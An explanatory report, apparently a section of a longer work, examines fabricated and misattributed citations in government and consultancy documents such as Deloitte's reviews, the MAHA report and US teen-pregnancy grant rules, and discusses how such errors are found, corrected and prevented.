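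The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has replaced its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) twice. In the review, the department described the first set of changes, dated 26 September 2025, as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Those changes included removing an invented quotation from a court, but the recommendations stayed the same. The department describes the second set, dated 3 February 2026, only as "identified corrections", so a reader would have to compare the two versions to find out what had changed.

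Accounts of Deloitte's quality control differ. SightsIn Plus reports that the firm used AI in early drafting and had human experts review the final document. But in a letter to the department on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If experts reviewed the final document, they evidently didn't look up its sources.

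### How much Deloitte repaid

iAfrica reports that Deloitte refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged, which would be two-thirds of the price. This is wrong. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives the value of the whole contract as A$439,000, or US$290,000. The supposed refund is therefore the full price in American dollars.

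The actual refund was A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the price. The Department of Finance gave that figure to a Senate hearing on 8 October, according to an Australian Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The employment department separately confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was more than A$97,000 (US$63,000). iAfrica also dates the refund to November, a month after the hearing.

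Both numbers in iAfrica's sentence come from real reports about this contract, so searching for either one would seem to confirm the sentence. A person could easily have made this mistake.

At the same Senate hearing, Finance officials admitted that they had learned of the errors from the media. They called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling" but didn't accept the Greens' description of it as unethical. The next day, the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee discussed the report and, more generally, the use of AI by the employment department's consultants (*Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26*, 2025).

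### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of why American children develop chronic diseases. It is usually called the MAHA report, after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". President Trump had ordered the commission to follow the assessment with a strategy for acting on it, so its account of causes mattered for later policy.

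The news site NOTUS looked up the report's references and found seven that didn't seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS she hadn't written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report credited to her. Other researchers said the report had misdescribed their published work. Some references to real papers listed the wrong authors or journal.

*The Washington Post* then examined the links. According to HealthDay (2026), the first version had 522 footnotes, and at least 21 of their links (4 per cent) led to dead pages. This percentage isn't an error rate for the references, because links to real pages also stop working when the pages move.

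The *Post* also found the marker "oaicite" attached to some of the web addresses. ChatGPT uses this marker to link part of an answer to a source, and the marker can remain in copied text. Like the tags in the Australian submissions, it is strong evidence that somebody got those addresses through ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the text or the false references elsewhere in the list. Together, the markers and nonexistent studies make AI the most likely explanation, but the administration didn't confirm it.

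Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, described the errors as "formatting issues" and promised a corrected version, which appeared a few hours later. The health department said that the substance of the report was unchanged. Citing a paper that its supposed author never wrote is a different kind of error from a misplaced bracket or an outdated link. A few hours is enough time to replace a reference, but hardly enough to read the new source and reconsider the claim it supports.

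### Seven citations in a US grant policy

The same health department, known as HHS, issued new rules in June 2026 for grants that fund local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. Applicants had to promote abstinence and teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body works. HHS also cancelled more than 50 existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

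Evidence mattered more here than in most policy documents because Congress reserves 75 per cent of the programme's grant money for repeating approaches that rigorous evaluation has proven effective. The rest is for testing new approaches. But HHS made body literacy compulsory for both kinds of grant, while noting a "near absence" of standards for teaching it nationwide.

HHS cited seven articles in support of body literacy. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers suing the department, checked all seven and reported in a court declaration that two appeared to be invented and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Other researchers call the errors in those three "title drift" and "venue laundering".

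The real articles, once found, didn't support the claims HHS had cited them for. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that HHS cited an article on sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners for a statement about how adolescents make decisions. HHS also cited a review of family planning methods that rely on tracking fertility to claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

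In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued on 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that HHS had cited studies that appear not to exist or not to support its claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors. According to the plaintiffs in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), the department's lawyers didn't try to justify the references. They argued that the emergency timetable left no room for a full discussion of the merits.

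The false citations were only one of the judge's reasons for blocking the new rules, and take up a few sentences of his 61-page opinion. He also found that HHS had probably set impermissibly vague conditions, required abstinence education without evidence that it works, and ignored evidence about contraception. He would probably have blocked the rules even if all seven articles had been real.

The decision is also provisional. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stopped HHS from applying the new policy until the court reaches a final ruling. It did not restore the cancelled grants, because another court may have to decide that question (Langreo, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*, 2026). The plaintiffs asked the court in early September to hold the funds, and the two sides were still arguing over that request in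 mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's case record.

Some reports make the ruling sound more damning than it is. HealthDay attributes the count of false articles to the judge, but he was quoting Talmor, who represented the plaintiffs. Crosscheck writes that HHS built its policy on citations that don't exist, although only two of the seven appear to be invented. It also attributes a sentence to the D.C. Circuit that the judge quoted from another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit.

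### Cases in Canada, Europe and elsewhere

Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province of about half a million people, had two cases within three months. CBC News reported in September 2025 that the province's ten-year plan for its schools cited at least 15 works that don't exist. One was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, and the same reference appears in a University of Victoria citation guide as an invented example. The false entry therefore seems to have been copied rather than guessed. A model could have learned the example from the web, but a person could also have copied it from the guide, so the entry alone doesn't prove that AI was involved.

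In November, the local news site *The Independent* found false citations in a 526-page report on health care that Deloitte had written for the same province. iAfrica gives the price as $1.2 million without naming the currency. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report. It said it stood by the recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report.

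Deloitte's Australian firm had apologised for similar errors a month earlier. The two firms are separate legal entities, so a new procedure in one doesn't automatically apply in the other.

Two 2025 reports on digital threats by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, contained errors. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them, about 5 per cent, were incorrect. iAfrica, which takes this count from the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that ENISA admitted the reports contained sources hallucinated by AI. The share isn't directly comparable with South Africa's, because an incorrect footnote may still cite a real source.

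KPMG, like Deloitte one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, produced a major report on AI that was found to be full of hallucinations (Hale, 2026). Hale also relays a warning that false citations are increasing from GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for detecting them. That tool raised many false alarms when Shi and colleagues tested it on real manuscripts, so somebody should check its findings by hand before repeating a count based on them.

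The most alarming recent case involves a factual error rather than a false citation. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* summarises a CNN story in which unnamed sources said that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report identified its cargo as material for nuclear weapons. Somebody had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake when aircraft were already in the air. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot was involved, so the story needs confirmation. If it is accurate, an unfounded claim got much further before anyone caught it than any of the false references did, and checking a library catalogue would not have exposed it.

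### Were the references added afterwards?

The table compares the five cases in which it is clear what happened to the conclusions.

| Document | Main faults | Found by | Use of AI | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 sources don't exist | Journalists | Inferred by the minister | Withdrawn with the draft |
| Deloitte's welfare review, Australia | Over a dozen false references, invented court quotation | Academic | Admitted | Unchanged |
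| MAHA report, US | Nonexistent studies, misdescribed research | Journalists | Inferred from markers | Unchanged, according to officials |
| Teen pregnancy grant rules, US | 2 of 7 articles apparently invented, 3 in the wrong journal | Opposing lawyer | Inferred by the judge | Blocked for now, mostly for other reasons |
| Deloitte's health report, Canada | False citations | Journalists | Admitted for some citations | Unchanged |

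False references can enter a document when a model writes a passage and its references together, as in the Calvenian brief, or when an author writes the passage first and then asks a model for sources to support it. Fabrication is probably more likely in the second case, because the model has to find a source for one specific sentence.

Deloitte's statement about the Canadian report describes the second way. South Africa's minister also spoke of citations that somebody had "included", which suggests that they were added to an existing draft but does not prove it. The markers in the MAHA report are consistent with either way. For the Australian review, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o in technical work, and critics suspected that the model had contributed to the analysis as well as the references.

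Only drafting records could settle the question. Saved drafts would show whether a sentence existed before its footnote, and prompt logs would show what the author asked for. None of the accounts of these cases cites such records, so the firms' and departments' descriptions of how they used AI remain unconfirmed.

### Whether the substance survives

Officials usually defend these reports by saying that the references were wrong but the substance was sound. The Australian department told reporters that "the substance of the independent review is retained" and that the recommendations hadn't changed. It declined to say whether it believed AI had caused the errors.

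This defence can be correct. Much of Deloitte's Australian work compared an IT system with the rules it was supposed to apply. A finding that the software imposes a penalty the rules don't allow depends only on the software and the rules, so citing a nonexistent law book doesn't affect it. Another reviewer could confirm the finding by repeating the test. A department that discarded the review because of its footnotes might leave a real fault in the penalty system.

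A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust the recommendations because they rested on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. That claim goes further than the evidence, since false references don't show that the tests of the IT system were wrong. But they do remove a reason to trust the parts readers can't check. The department bought an independent review to get somebody else's careful judgement, and its writers had evidently not opened some of the works they cited.

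Rudge told the *Guardian* that where the first version had cited one false work, the corrected version often cited five or more real ones. He inferred that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source. If a claim came from a study and the author merely garbled the reference, the correction should cite that one study. Several new sources suggest that somebody looked for support after the claim was published.

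The same reasoning applies whenever officials remove false sources and change nothing else. If the conclusions are just as strong without the references, the references never supported them, and readers need to know what did. Sometimes the conclusions had other good support, such as a test of the software or other studies the writers had read. Where they had none, the correction leaves an unsupported claim that looks better than before. The Oregon lawyers did much the same thing when they deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law.

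A fair assessment would go through the document sentence by sentence. For each false reference, the assessor would identify the claim it supported, look for independent evidence, and check whether any recommendation depended on that claim. In the Calvenian brief, the Audit Office's report would still support the claim that meters reduce pumping if the study by Aldane and Kosti were removed.

No published assessment of this kind accompanies the official statements in these cases. The closest is the American judgment, in which the judge compared the department's requirements with the evidence it had offered. The judge could do this because US law requires agencies to give reasonable explanations for their decisions. A consultancy has no similar duty to the public, although its client can write one into the contract.

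### Rules on disclosure

According to iAfrica, the Canadian government now requires bidders for its contracts to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and it may assess the risks at any point before or after it awards the contract.

A clause like this would help in cases such as the Australian one, where readers first learned about GPT-4o from the corrected version. The client could ask which sections involved a model, check those first, and refuse some uses, such as finding sources. However, a firm would satisfy the clause by stating in one sentence that it intends to use AI for "research support", and intentions stated before a contract are weak evidence of what an analyst will do close to a deadline. The rule also wouldn't cover documents that civil servants write themselves, as appears to have happened with the South African draft. It is a federal rule, so it presumably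 doesn't bind the province that published the two faulty reports.

Disclosing AI use helps the client know what to check, but someone still has to check it. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, made this point about ENISA in a LinkedIn post. She saw no compulsory verification step, no checks on where sources came from and no clear rule on AI use. She hadn't based her criticism on an inspection of the agency's procedures, but anyone who had tried to find the 26 sources would have noticed a problem.

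A contract could require the supplier to deliver a copy of every source it cites, with the relevant passage marked. This would expose fabricated references at once, because the supplier can't provide a copy of a study that doesn't exist. It would also make misattributed references much easier to find, because the supplier would have to open each source to mark the passage.

The financial incentive in Australia was weaker. Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of its fee, and the employment department declined to say whether it would seek a full refund or hire the firm again. The bad publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the A$97,587 refund. But publicity depends on someone outside the contract finding the errors, which a firm may reasonably consider unlikely.

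### Which documents somebody checked

These cases can't show how common fabrication is in government documents, because nobody knows how many such documents officials and consultants wrote with AI or how many of those anyone checked. The share of nonexistent references in South Africa's draft policy was almost five times the 1.9 per cent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for preprints on SSRN. But the draft became news because its reference list was bad, and policies with genuine references don't make the news for them.

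The documents that people check are also unusual. The MAHA report and the grant rules were politically contentious, so opponents had a reason to examine every footnote. South Africa's policy and KPMG's report were about AI, which made their false citations more embarrassing and more newsworthy. Rudge works on Australian law, and outside researchers found ENISA's errors by examining its footnotes. A brief on well licensing in one province of Calvenia would have few expert readers and no organised opposition, even though models are most likely to invent sources on local subjects with little written about them.

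Selection also affects which kinds of fault appear in these cases. Anyone with a search engine can look for a missing study, and the result is easy to explain in a news report. It takes a lawyer to establish that a brief has misread how two laws interact, and the finding may be disputed. The cases include few false claims about how laws interact and few unsupported conclusions, but this is weak evidence that such faults are rare in government documents.

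False sources can also reach an official document without any official using a model. Some of the invented references in submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries ended up in the committees' own reports, according to AGI's *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026). A reader who traced such a reference from the report to the submission might mistake the submission for a second source.
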